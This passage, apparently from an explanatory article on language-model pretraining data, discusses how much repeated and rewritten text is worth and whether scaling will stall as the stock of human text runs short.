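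The formula implies that repeats lose value when the model has more human text per parameter, but Chai and Xiong found that repeats hold their value better as training tokens per parameter increase. They suspect the discrepancy comes from the method Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis used, which derives a token's value from a fitted curve. Where that curve is nearly flat, a tiny error in the loss becomes a large error in the value. This kind of formula also cannot describe runs in which repetition made a model worse than a single pass would have.

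### Will scaling stall for lack of data?

If training compute grows fourfold a year and the amount of training text should grow with its square root, the need for text doubles every year. A laboratory that used 36 trillion tokens in 2025 would then reach 300 trillion in about three years. The uncertainty about the stock of text, from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens, is a factor of ten, which equals more than three years of growth at this rate.

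Those who expect scaling to stall can point out that every known way of getting more training out of the same text has diminishing returns. Repeated tokens lose half their value after several passes. Kim and colleagues found that the benefit of rewriting the same page more times also levels off. Rewriting helped much less with the stronger DCLM corpus, and leading laboratories presumably start from text that is at least as well selected. If the need for text doubles every year, even a method that makes human text go five times as far postpones the shortage by only a little over two years.

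Developers may avoid a stall because they could make better use of the text they have. Yu and Xiong argue that human text is underused rather than exhausted, because their faithful rewrites were worth several times as much as repetition. Their models with 1.1 and 2 billion parameters outscored models trained on an equal amount of fresh human text, although on benchmarks rather than test loss. Kim and colleagues got more out of the same pages with megadocs, whose advantage over separate rewrites was still growing at 32 rewrites per page. Forecasts of the stock of human text also leave out private text and most printed books. In mathematics and code, programs can check new answers without more human writing.

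The evidence suggests that progress is more likely to become gradually more expensive than to halt suddenly. Repetition alone, at four or five passes, could make existing text go several times as far for a model with many training tokens per parameter, at no cost beyond the training itself. Rewrites add little to the cost of training a large model, so even a modest benefit justifies some of them. The size of that benefit at the frontier remains uncertain. The largest run in which researchers have counted the cost of rewriting and checked the forecast used $10^{22}$ FLOPs, and its human text had obvious gaps for the rewrites to fill.
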